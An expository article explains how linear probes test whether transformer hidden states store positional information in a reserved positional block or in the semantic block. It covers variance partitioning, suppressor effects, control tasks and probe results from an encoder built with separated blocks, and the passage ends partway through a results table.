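# Subspace probing: testing whether a property is stored in the positional or the semantic part of a learned vector

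## Hidden vectors, position and probes

Subspace probing tests which part of a neural network's internal vectors carries a given property of the input. A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that must hold both the word's meaning in context and its position. In most models the two can mix freely, but some designers reserve a few of the numbers for position and leave the rest for meaning. Subspace probing checks whether this division holds after training. Researchers train simple predictors on one part of the vector at a time, delete parts or swap them between inputs, and compare which properties they can still recover.

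### From tokens to hidden states

A text model takes its input as *tokens*, which can be common words, fragments of rare words or punctuation marks. The model has a learned vector, called an *embedding*, for every token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each input token. Image models similarly start by turning small square patches of the picture into vectors.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *transformer*, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it in stages. The vector for one token at one stage is called a *hidden state*. In the original model, every hidden state had 512 coordinates. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every text, and only the later stages distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money.

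A *layer* is one stage of revision. It consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each computes an update that the network adds to the vector already there. Leaving aside some rescaling:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a hidden state as the vector that entered the first layer plus every update so far. An early layer's update therefore stays in the vector unless a later update cancels it.

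*Attention* is the only step that moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score. The softmax function turns all of token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and token i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Several *heads* do this in parallel with their own matrices (the original model had eight), and a last matrix combines their results into the update. In an *encoder*, a model that produces vectors for a finished text, every token attends to every other. A *causal* model, which writes text one token at a time, uses a mask to hide later tokens from each token.

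The *feed-forward* step processes each token's hidden state separately, using the same weights for every token. It expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 coordinates in the original model), sets negative numbers to zero, and compresses the result back to the old length. This step can combine any coordinate of a hidden state with any other, which matters for networks designed to keep some coordinates separate.

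### How position gets in

Attention by itself ignores order. Li (2026) proves in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that if P is any reordering of the tokens X, then Attention(PX) = P·Attention(X). An encoder without position information would therefore give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same three vectors in a different order. Designers can add position information in several ways.

The oldest method adds a position vector to each word vector. Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths and made them as long as the word embeddings "so that the two can be summed". BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, learns its position vectors but adds them in the same way. Addition does not reserve any coordinates for position. Suppose vectors had three coordinates. The word vector (1, 0, 2) plus the position vector (2, 1, 0) gives (3,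 1, 2), and so does the word vector (2, 1, 1) plus the position vector (1, 0, 1). Each coordinate of the sum combines word and position, and the sum alone does not reveal which pair produced it. Training may still arrange word vectors and position vectors along different directions, which would make the two parts separable, but the designer does not choose those directions and has to find them.

A second option is to concatenate the position and word vectors, placing them side by side instead of adding them. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) presents an encoder whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, 48 for position and 720 for meaning. A *block* is a fixed group of coordinates that the architecture sets apart in this way. The *positional block* and *semantic block* are named for what the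 designer intended them to hold, which may differ from what the trained network stores there.

Many newer models apply position only to the attention scores and add no position vector to the hidden state. With a *relative bias*, used in the text model T5, each head learns one number for each range of distances between tokens and adds it to the score. The ranges are narrow for near tokens and wide for far ones. *Rotary encoding*, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls the predominant method, splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair at a different rate. The angle is proportional to m for the query of token m and to n for the key of token n, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference n − m.

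In their introduction, Lequeu and colleagues conclude from this that relative methods leave no persistent trace of position in the hidden states. That does not follow, because the attention weights depend on position and determine the update that goes into the hidden state.

In a causal model, even a head that attends equally to every visible token can encode position. Suppose the first token has the value 1 and all others 0. The head then outputs 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/100 at the hundredth, so position can be read from its output. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models with no positional encoding and still found absolute position in them. They conjectured that the models do something similar, counting each token's predecessors. The form of the signal is less settled. *Latent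 Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) points to variance, but *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that, in almost all layers, the similarity between a token's vector and the vector at the last position predicts position better than variance does.

Rotary models show the same leak. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position explains about attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models beyond what distance explains. When they removed the causal mask, 9% to 35% of the effect remained, which they attribute to the hidden states. This split assumes that the effects of the mask and the hidden states are additive, which they treat as approximate.

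An encoder has no causal mask, but each text still has a beginning and an end. A token near the beginning has few neighbours on its left, so an attention head that gives more weight to tokens on the left will produce a different output there than elsewhere in the text.

### Three kinds of position

"Position" can mean the place in the whole text, the number of the sentence, or the place within the sentence. Lequeu and colleagues test for all three. Take the text "Rain fell. The river rose fast." and count from 0:

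| Token | Rain | fell | . | The | river | rose | fast | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Segment-level position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Within-segment position | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

*Absolute position* is the token's index in the whole input, which Lequeu and colleagues divide by the input length, 512 tokens, for their tests. *Segment-level position* is the number of the sentence or paragraph containing the token, which increases by one after closing punctuation or a line break. *Within-segment position* is the token's distance from the segment's first token, divided by one less than the segment's length so that it runs from 0 to 1.

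Absolute and segment-level position increase together, so a predictor that has one almost has the other. Within-segment position returns to 0 at the start of each sentence. In a twenty-sentence document, its plot against absolute position is a sawtooth with twenty teeth, which no straight line can fit. However, much of within-segment position can be predicted from the words themselves. The full stop at the end of a sentence always has the value 1, and "the" opens many sentences, where the value is 0.

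### Linear probes, scores and controls

A *probe* is a small predictor that researchers train on hidden states while the network itself stays frozen. A *linear probe* can only weight the coordinates and add them up. For a numerical property y, such as position, its prediction is

ŷ = w·h + b

and training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the sum of (y − ŷ)² over all examples, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. This is *ridge regression*. The penalty keeps a probe with hundreds of weights from fitting accidents of the sample. For a category, such as part of speech, the probe computes one score per category and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

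Numerical predictions get the score R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

In the eight-token text, the absolute positions 0 to 7 have a mean of 3.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 42. A probe that is off by one position on every token has squared errors that add up to 8, so its R² is 1 − 8/42, or 0.81. If it is off by two positions on every token, its R² drops to 0.24. A probe that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0.

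Because a probe can memorise its training examples, only its score on *held-out data*, examples it never trained on, is good evidence about the hidden states. Lequeu and colleagues trained on 400 documents and tested on 100 others. On held-out data, R² can be negative, which means the probe predicts worse than the mean would. Their results also suggest that relative methods leave some trace of absolute position, although they are supposed to leave none. At the best layer of each model, a linear probe for absolute position reached an R² of 0.50 in an encoder with relative bias and 0.32 in one with rotary encoding. These scores are well above zero, though weak compared with the 0.99 reached in an encoder with added position vectors.

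Probes for categories are usually scored by accuracy, which means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing. Ruscio and colleagues probed for the topic of a text, with four equally common topics, so chance was 0.25. At the positions that received the most attention in the Qwen model, the probe scored 0.219, no better than chance. At the best positions in the Mistral model, it scored 0.415.

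An above-chance score doesn't show how much of the result comes from the vector and how much from what the probe learned itself. To check this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe on these tags as well. On ELMo, a text model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one nonlinear layer scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one, which had ample capacity to memorise the random tags. The nonlinear probe's low selectivity is a good reason to keep using linear probes.

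The control is simpler for a numerical target. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains the probe on ten random shuffles of the targets as a control, then reports the fraction by which training on the real targets reduces the control's error.

However, control tasks have a weakness, because hidden states can hold information that helps a probe predict random labels. If each word has a fixed label, any hidden state that preserves the word's identity also determines its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, although it was selective by another test in the same paper.

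A probe trained to detect another property can rely on position instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Inserting early states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

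### Subspaces, blocks and projection

A *subspace* is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling. In three dimensions it can be a line or a plane through the origin. If the designer reserves the first coordinate of the earlier hidden state h = (3, 1, 2) for position, the positional block is the line along the first axis, where h has the component 3. The semantic block is the plane of the other two axes, where h has the components (1, 2). A *restricted probe* gets only the positional or only the semantic components as input.

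Training need not respect the axes. Suppose position in fact varies along the diagonal u = (1, 1, 0). *Projecting* h onto u gives the component of h in that direction:

(h·u / ‖u‖²) u = (4/2)(1, 1, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

*Projecting out* u means subtracting this component, which leaves (1, −1, 2). The dot product of the remainder with u is zero, so a probe that uses only the component along u can't recover anything from it. The diagonal is a subspace but not a block, and it runs through both of the designer's compartments, so a probe restricted to either one could pick up some of the position. There are formal limits on what restricted probes can prove in such cases, and these need separate treatment.

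### Decodable, located, used

Saying that a network stores position in some block can mean several things. Position is *decodable* from the hidden states if a probe can recover it. It is *located* in a block if a probe can recover it from that block and not from the other, which takes at least two probes to establish, each restricted to one block. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it. A probe cannot show that position is used, however high its score. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

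*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* provides an extreme case. The study froze a causal transformer with random weights before any training, fed it random vectors, and used a small nonlinear probe to look for position. The probe could decode position, and did so better as the number of transformer layers increased. The transformer had learned nothing, so it can hardly have been using position for a task.

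A designer who reserves a block of the vector for position decides where the position vector enters and which matrices write to which coordinates, but this does not determine where the trained network stores position. In the encoder of Lequeu and colleagues, position can reach the semantic block in two ways. The attention weights that mix the semantic vectors come partly from the positional block, and the feed-forward step takes both blocks as input before it writes to each. The trained network may also store place in the document differently from place in the sentence.

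## What probing one part of a vector can and cannot show

Suppose a hidden state x = [p; s] concatenates a positional block p and a semantic block s. To test where a property y is stored, a researcher can train one probe on p, another on s and a third on the whole vector. None of the resulting scores, R²(p), R²(s) and R²(p, s), is much evidence of location by itself. The semantic block can be relevant to y even when R²(s) is low, as a small example will show.

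### Dividing the score between two blocks

Subtracting the scores from one another gives three more quantities:

what p adds = R²(p, s) − R²(s)

what s adds = R²(p, s) − R²(p)

the shared part = R²(p) + R²(s) − R²(p, s)

The three quantities add up to R²(p, s). Statisticians call this method commonality analysis, while brain-imaging researchers call it variance partitioning, as *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* notes. It also works on features from neural networks. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* regresses people's ratings of faces on 128 "identity" features, on 26 "object" features and on all 154 together, then computes the three quantities on faces not used to fit the regressions.

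The method needs a separate regression for every combination of blocks, which is 2^m − 1 regressions for m blocks, so three for two blocks and seven for three. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* uses up to 22 feature spaces, which would require over four million regressions.

With two blocks, there are four pure patterns. In the table, y has variance 1, and n is a nuisance variable with variance 9, independent of y. Each score is what the best linear probe would achieve with unlimited data.

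| Where a probe finds y | Contents | R²(p) | R²(s) | R²(p, s) | p adds | s adds | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in p | p = y, s = n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only in s | p = n, s = y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In either | p = y, s = y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only jointly | p = y + n, s = n | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

When the positional and semantic parts both store a property, a probe trained on either part alone already gets a full score, so adding the other part doesn't improve it. Someone who looked only at the improvement from adding each part would wrongly conclude that neither stores the property.

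### A block that predicts nothing alone

The last row needs working through. The variance of p = y + n is 1 + 9 = 10, and its covariance with y is 1. For a single predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R²(p) = 1² / (1 × 10) = 0.1

The semantic block s contains only n, which is independent of y, so R²(s) = 0. A probe given both blocks can recover y exactly by subtracting s from the positional block (p − s = y), so its R² is 1. Without s, the score falls to 0.1. The probe therefore needs the semantic block to predict y accurately, even though that block alone contains no information about y.

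Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, explains that, for normally distributed variables, the second source helps because it accounts for part of the first source's value. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model must use the patient's age to correct the reading. In a text encoder, n could be a word-dependent disturbance that the feed-forward step writes into both blocks.

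The weights of a probe trained on the whole vector therefore don't show where y is. In the example, they are 1 for p and −1 for s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction to show that two inputs can seem equally important from their weights, although one of them carries only the suppressor.

The 0.9 that s adds is misleading in the same way, because it looks like strong evidence that the semantic block stores position. According to *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, suppression can inflate the joint score and, with it, the apparent contribution of a single predictor. The negative shared part is a sign of suppression, and *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* interprets negative values the same way.

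Papers differ in how they treat negative shared values. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* reports them but bases its interpretation mainly on what each predictor adds, because the sign of the shared part is hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated. Relying on what each predictor adds would be a poor rule for blocks of a hidden state. In the y and n example, it would discard the shared value of −0.9 and keep the misleading 0.9 that s adds. Reporting all three raw scores avoids this problem because readers can see that R²(s) = 0.

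A shared part of zero can mislead too. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b are independent with variances 0.6 and 0.4, and a network stores a in p and b in s. The scores are R²(p) = 0.6, R²(s) = 0.4 and R²(p, s) = 1, a clean division of labour. Now suppose another network builds y from independent parts c and d, with variances 0.4 and 0.6. It stores c in both blocks, hides d in p behind a nuisance m of variance 1.2, and keeps a copy of m in s:

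p = (c, d + m), s = (c, m)

A probe on p recovers all of c and a third of d's variance, so R²(p) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A probe on s recovers only c, which gives 0.4, and a probe on both blocks recovers everything, which gives 1. These scores match the first network's, although this network stores c in both blocks and most of d can be recovered only by combining them. The duplicated part and the part that requires both blocks are each 0.4 of the variance, so they cancel when the separate scores are added.

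In Barrett's general version of the problem, two sources can hold unique, redundant and joint information about a target, but the available scores determine only the difference between the joint and the redundant information. Separating them requires a further definition, and several exist. For normally distributed variables and a single target number, Barrett proves that a broad class of these definitions reduces to the same rule, which sets the redundant information equal to whatever the weaker source provides. This rule gives the same answer for both networks above, so it can't distinguish them. A simpler check that can is training a probe to predict one block from the other. The probe fails in the first network, where the blocks are uncorrelated, but recovers c and part of d + m in the second.

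### Conditional probing

Measuring what p adds is a special case of *conditional probing*, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*. Earlier work usually compared a hidden state with a baseline, such as the word's context-free embedding, by subtracting one score from the other. This comparison fails when the two contain different information. For example, a word's spelling might determine its part of speech nine times out of ten, while a hidden state encodes the part of speech only in the remaining cases. The hidden state would then score far below the baseline, even though it provides the information the baseline lacks.

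Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline and φ for the hidden state, the measure is

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros replace the missing hidden state and carry no information. If B = s, φ = p, and performance is measured by R², this is how much p adds to the R² obtained from s alone.

The theory behind the method is *usable information*, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. By that standard, no layer of a network can hold more information than the input, and any hidden state from which the input could be reconstructed holds all of it. Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a family V of predictors, for instance linear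 ones. They define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Usable information is the drop in a predictor's expected surprise, −log f, when it is given X. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of variance ½, the surprise is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information is then the variance of y minus the mean squared error, which equals R² times the variance of y. Splitting R² between two blocks of the vector therefore also splits the usable information, in different units.

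Hewitt and colleagues' case study examines how long a network, ELMo, keeps grammatical information. ELMo has a context-free embedding layer and two contextual layers above it. With the older subtraction, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Subtracting the older measure from the conditional one leaves Perf([B; φ]) − Perf(φ), the information in the word's embedding that the layer no longer makes accessible. This was 0.02 bits in the first layer and 0.04 in the second, so half of the apparent decline was loss of information about the word itself.

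RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, gave a similar result. Part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers according to the older measure, but the conditional measure showed that the part not available from the embedding persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

ELMo's first-layer score for sentiment was 0.18 by the older measure and 0.17 by the conditional one, which implies that giving the probe the embedding made it slightly worse. In theory that cannot happen, because a probe can set the weights on an unwanted input to zero. The 0.01 difference must therefore come from rounding or imperfect training, and other differences this small may too.

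Conditional probing also doesn't protect against suppressors. Hewitt and colleagues prove that a variable adds nothing if it is independent of the property and the baseline taken together. The block s = n is independent of y but not of the pair y and p, so conditional probing assigns it 0.9. The method measures what a block contributes to a prediction, not whether y is located there.

### Why the blocks must come first

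A linear probe on the whole vector is indifferent to the choice of coordinates. Let A be any invertible matrix and replace every hidden state h by h′ = Ah. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the matching change of weights, w′ = A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, applied to w). The prediction then stays the same:

w′·h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that two networks whose features differ only by such a transformation have exactly the same linear probing loss on any data.

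The scores of single blocks have no such protection. Take the joint example again, p = y + n and s = n, and mix the two coordinates. Every version below is invertible, so the full probe always scores 1:

| New first block | New second block | R² of first | R² of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = y + n | s = n | 0.1 | 0 |
| p − s = y | s = n | 1 | 0 |
| s = n | p − s = y | 0 | 1 |
| p − 0.9s = y + 0.1n | p − 1.1s = y − 0.1n | 0.92 | 0.92 |

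The same information produces all four patterns. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes the general danger that restricting the probes can make a property seem accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another, although the information has not changed.

A network's output does not determine which coordinates are right for its hidden vectors. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard technical conditions, two models with identical outputs have final hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) multiplies the hidden vectors of a trained classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusts the last layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015, but the similarities between the hidden vectors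 changed substantially.

Separately trained networks differ in a similar way. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) trained probes for nine language tasks on BERT models that started from different random weights. The models scored about equally well, but the subspaces the probes found in different models were more than 80 degrees apart (90 is perpendicular).

A block test needs blocks that were fixed independently of the probe. An architecture with a reserved positional block provides them. Some of its matrices act on only one block, so mixing the blocks would usually produce a network that the architecture doesn't allow. If a researcher picks the subspace after seeing the probe, the test becomes circular, because the line along the probe's weight vector always contains everything the probe can read. Calling that line "the position subspace" adds nothing. Researchers who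 search for informative dimensions therefore have to validate their choice on fresh data or by intervention.

Transformations within p or within s leave all three scores unchanged, so a block test does not depend on the meaning of individual coordinates. If training replaces s with s + Mp for some matrix M, then R²(p) and R²(p, s) stay the same, and so does what s adds to p. Only R²(s) and the quantities computed from it change. This kind of leak can make position decodable from the semantic block without giving that block any information that the positional block lacks.

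The full probe's invariance to invertible linear transformations also has limits. Most of these transformations change the length of w, and therefore the ridge penalty λ‖w‖², so a penalised probe is only approximately invariant. For example, stretching a direction lets the probe use it with a smaller weight, and so a smaller penalty. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that a measure with this invariance cannot tell representations apart once they have at least as many coordinates as there are examples. The equivalent failure for a probe is that it can fit any target perfectly on the training set.

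### How many directions a probe reads

A linear probe for a number, such as absolute position, has one weight vector and reads one direction of the hidden state. A probe for K categories has K weight vectors but reads at most K − 1 directions. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*. The probe gives category j the score

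f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j

and predicts the category with the highest score. Only differences between scores matter, and each of them depends on x through a difference of weight vectors. All of those can be built from the K − 1 vectors w_1 − w_K, …, w_{K−1} − w_K, which span at most K − 1 dimensions. Deleting the rest of x changes no score difference, so the predictions stay the same.

Hoang and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 11 places in a list held the item that a question asked for. The hidden states had at least 1,024 dimensions, but such a probe uses at most ten directions in that space, or at most six when there are seven possible places.

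*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) uses a slightly looser bound, K directions, to analyze probes for images. It decomposes the probe's weight matrix into its principal directions, keeps only the strongest k, projects the features onto them and measures the original probe's accuracy on the projected features. Because neither the network nor the probe changes, any loss of accuracy comes from the removed directions.

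Because of the bound, a probe that predicts absolute position almost perfectly from 768 coordinates shows only that one direction is sufficient. The other 767 directions may contain no information about position or several more copies of it, and telling these cases apart requires removing the first direction and probing again. The first direction may also combine coordinates from both the positional and the semantic parts. A category probe may use fewer directions than the bound allows. For example, a linear probe can identify each of twelve points on a circle, which lie in only two dimensions.

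### Confounds and controls

In the encoder of Lequeu and colleagues, a probe on the semantic block has 720 weights, compared with 48 for a probe on the positional block, and more directions in which to detect position. To control for this, a researcher can train probes on many random 48-dimensional subspaces of the semantic block and compare their scores with the positional block's. If the random subspaces do as well as the positional block, the semantic block's size does not explain its score.

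A poor result from the random subspaces is harder to interpret, because the property may be concentrated in a direction that they mostly miss. Suppose that position has variance 1 and lies along a single direction of the 720-coordinate block, and that every direction also carries independent noise of variance 0.1. A probe on the whole block reaches an R² of 1/1.1, or 0.91. A random 48-dimensional subspace retains on average 48/720, or one fifteenth, of the squared length of the position direction, so its R² drops to about 0.067/(0.067 + 0.1) = 0.40. The equal-size scores should therefore accompany the whole-block score, not replace it.

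The number of inputs can also affect a joint probe's score. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* adds 1,431 interpretable features to the hidden states of speech models and predicts brain activity from the combination. To check whether the gain came only from having more inputs, it also tests adding 1,280 coordinates from another layer or another model. The interpretable features raised the correlation by 0.012 to 0.014, compared with 0.001 to 0.006 for the added coordinates.

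The same study gives each group of features its own ridge penalty. For two blocks, the probe would minimise

‖y − X_p w_p − X_s w_s‖² + λ_p‖w_p‖² + λ_s‖w_s‖²

where the rows of X_p and X_s are the two blocks of each example. With one common penalty, a value strong enough for 720 noisy coordinates may shrink the weights on the other 48 too far, and the joint probe can end up below the probe on p alone. The speech study also sets negative R² scores to zero, since a negative share of variance has no meaning. That is defensible for the three raw scores. For the shared part, it would erase the evidence of suppression.

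A second confound is a property that is merely correlated with position. Word identity is the obvious example, since it predicts much of within-segment position. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* faces the same problem in brain scans, where a spot that appears to respond to both sound and meaning may respond to a single feature correlated with both. Conditional probing can control for word identity by using the word's context-free embedding as the baseline. The gain of the probe on [embedding; s] over that baseline then measures only what s adds beyond the word's identity. Longer cues, such as phrases typical of conclusions, need their own baselines. A baseline can also act as a suppressor, so its separate score should be reported along with the difference.

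Linear probes miss properties that a network encodes nonlinearly. For example, let p and s each be +1 or −1 at random, and let y be their product. Linear probes on p, on s and on both all score 0, although p and s together determine y. A probe that can multiply two coordinates scores 1. Lee and Kondor show that such polynomial probes are the natural next step after linear ones. If a family of probes has a limited number of free parameters and stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates and every shift, it must consist of the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. On a task that required comparing two tokens, a simple degree-2 probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones.

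However, the extra power makes the problem of block size worse. An unrestricted polynomial of degree 2 in n coordinates has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 coefficients, which is 1,225 for a 48-coordinate block and 260,281 for a 720-coordinate block. The larger block therefore has more than 200 times as many coefficients as the smaller one, compared with about 15 times as many for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor use a smaller family of polynomials, built from a few products of two linear terms. Changing coordinates does not change this family.

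The more coefficients a probe has, the more it can learn by itself. Besides the random labels of Hewitt and Liang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use two further controls. They score a probe by *codelength*, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the probe's help plus the bits needed to describe the probe:

L = −(expected sum of log₂ p(y|x)) + KL(β‖γ)

The last term grows as the distribution β of the trained weights moves away from a simple prior γ that favours small and sparse weights. A probe on a large block is therefore penalised for the weights it actually uses, which partly corrects for unequal block sizes. They then compare each codelength with that of the same probe on the same network before training.

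An untrained network is an especially useful control when probing separate blocks of a vector. The designer feeds the position vectors into the positional block from the start, so a probe can score well there before the network has learned anything. In the semantic block, a probe of the untrained network shows how much positional information gets in through random attention and feed-forward weights. Only the score above that level comes from training.

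## A text encoder built with a separate positional block

In May 2026, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski presented an encoder that suits a block test well, because they fixed its positional and semantic blocks before training. They took the design of NeoBERT, an existing text encoder, divided its hidden states in two and trained the network from scratch on *masked language modelling*, the task of predicting words hidden from a text. After training, linear probes recovered absolute position mainly from the positional block, as intended, but within-segment position almost entirely from the semantic block.

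### How the design separates the blocks

A hidden state in this encoder is h = [p; s], with 48 coordinates in p and 720 in s. At the input, s is the word's embedding and p is a learned vector that depends only on the token's index.

Each block has its own query, key and value matrices. A pair of tokens therefore gets two dot products, one from each block, and the network adds both to a relative bias b. Leaving scaling aside, the score that token i gives token j is

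score(i, j) = q_s(i)·k_s(j) + q_p(i)·k_p(j) + b(i − j)

The bias works as it does in T5. It can differ between left and right, and it does not distinguish between distances beyond 128 tokens. Softmax turns the scores into one set of weights α, which both blocks share:

s′(i) = s(i) + Σⱼ α(i, j) v_s(j)

p′(i) = p(i) + Σⱼ α(i, j) v_p(j)

Every input begins and ends with a marker token. The positional term and the relative bias do not apply to these markers, which get learned weights instead. As a result, a head cannot measure how far a token is from the start of the text by attending to the start marker.

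Each block is also normalised separately. Networks usually rescale a hidden state before each step to keep its size within bounds, but rescaling the whole vector at once would leak information between the blocks. Suppose the positional coordinate p is 3 and the semantic coordinate s is 4. The vector has length 5, so dividing by the length turns s into 0.8. If p were 0, s would become 1. The semantic coordinate would then vary with the positional one even though no matrix connects them.

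The separation ends at the feed-forward step, which reads from and writes to both blocks. This step is a *SwiGLU*, which computes two sets of weighted sums of its input, passes one set through a smooth curve that is close to zero for strongly negative values, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. It can therefore multiply a positional feature by a semantic one, such as "near the end of the text" by "is a full stop".

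The network predicts the hidden words from only the 720 semantic coordinates of its last layer. That layer's positional block has no effect on the prediction, so training does not shape it, and Lequeu and colleagues leave it out of their main results.

### Where information can cross

Positional information can pass from p to s through the shared attention weights or, more directly, through the feed-forward step, which can copy a positional feature into s.

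The relative bias is a separate source of positional information. It affects the semantic block s through the attention weights, bypassing the positional block p. A positional signal in s may therefore have come from the relative bias rather than from p.

Information also flows from the semantic block to the positional block. The attention weights that mix the positional values depend on the words, and the feed-forward step can write semantic features into p. Because the loss depends only on s, training adds information to p only when a later attention or feed-forward step can use it to improve word predictions.

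The structure learned in p is fairly simple. Lequeu and colleagues found that the learned position vectors vary mainly in two directions, along slow waves, and have far fewer effective dimensions than those of BERT and three other encoders. They then plotted the positional block of each token in a long document along the two directions of greatest variation. Tokens from the same sentence formed a cluster, and the clusters became more distinct in deeper layers. The input position vectors contain no information about sentences, so this structure must have come from the words.

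To find out how structure gets into the positional block, Lequeu and colleagues trained a variant with two feed-forward steps per layer, one for each block. The blocks still shared their attention weights, but the sentence clusters did not form. They conclude that shared attention alone seems insufficient for encoding structure in the positional block. The variant could also be used to study how position gets into the semantic block. In the variant, this can happen only through attention, so probing the semantic block for within-segment position would show how much a shared feed-forward step contributes.

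### What the probes recovered from each block

Lequeu and colleagues joined texts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into 500 documents of 512 tokens. They trained ridge probes on 400 of them, tested on the other 100 and averaged the results over five random seeds. The probes predicted absolute, segment-level and within-segment position, each from the whole hidden state, the positional block or the semantic block.

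The last two columns of the table show what each block adds to the score of the other.

| Target | Layer | Both blocks | Positional only | Semantic only | Positional adds | Semantic adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
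| | 4 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Segment-level position | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| | 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| | 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| | 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Within-segment position | 0 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| | 1 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| | 2 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
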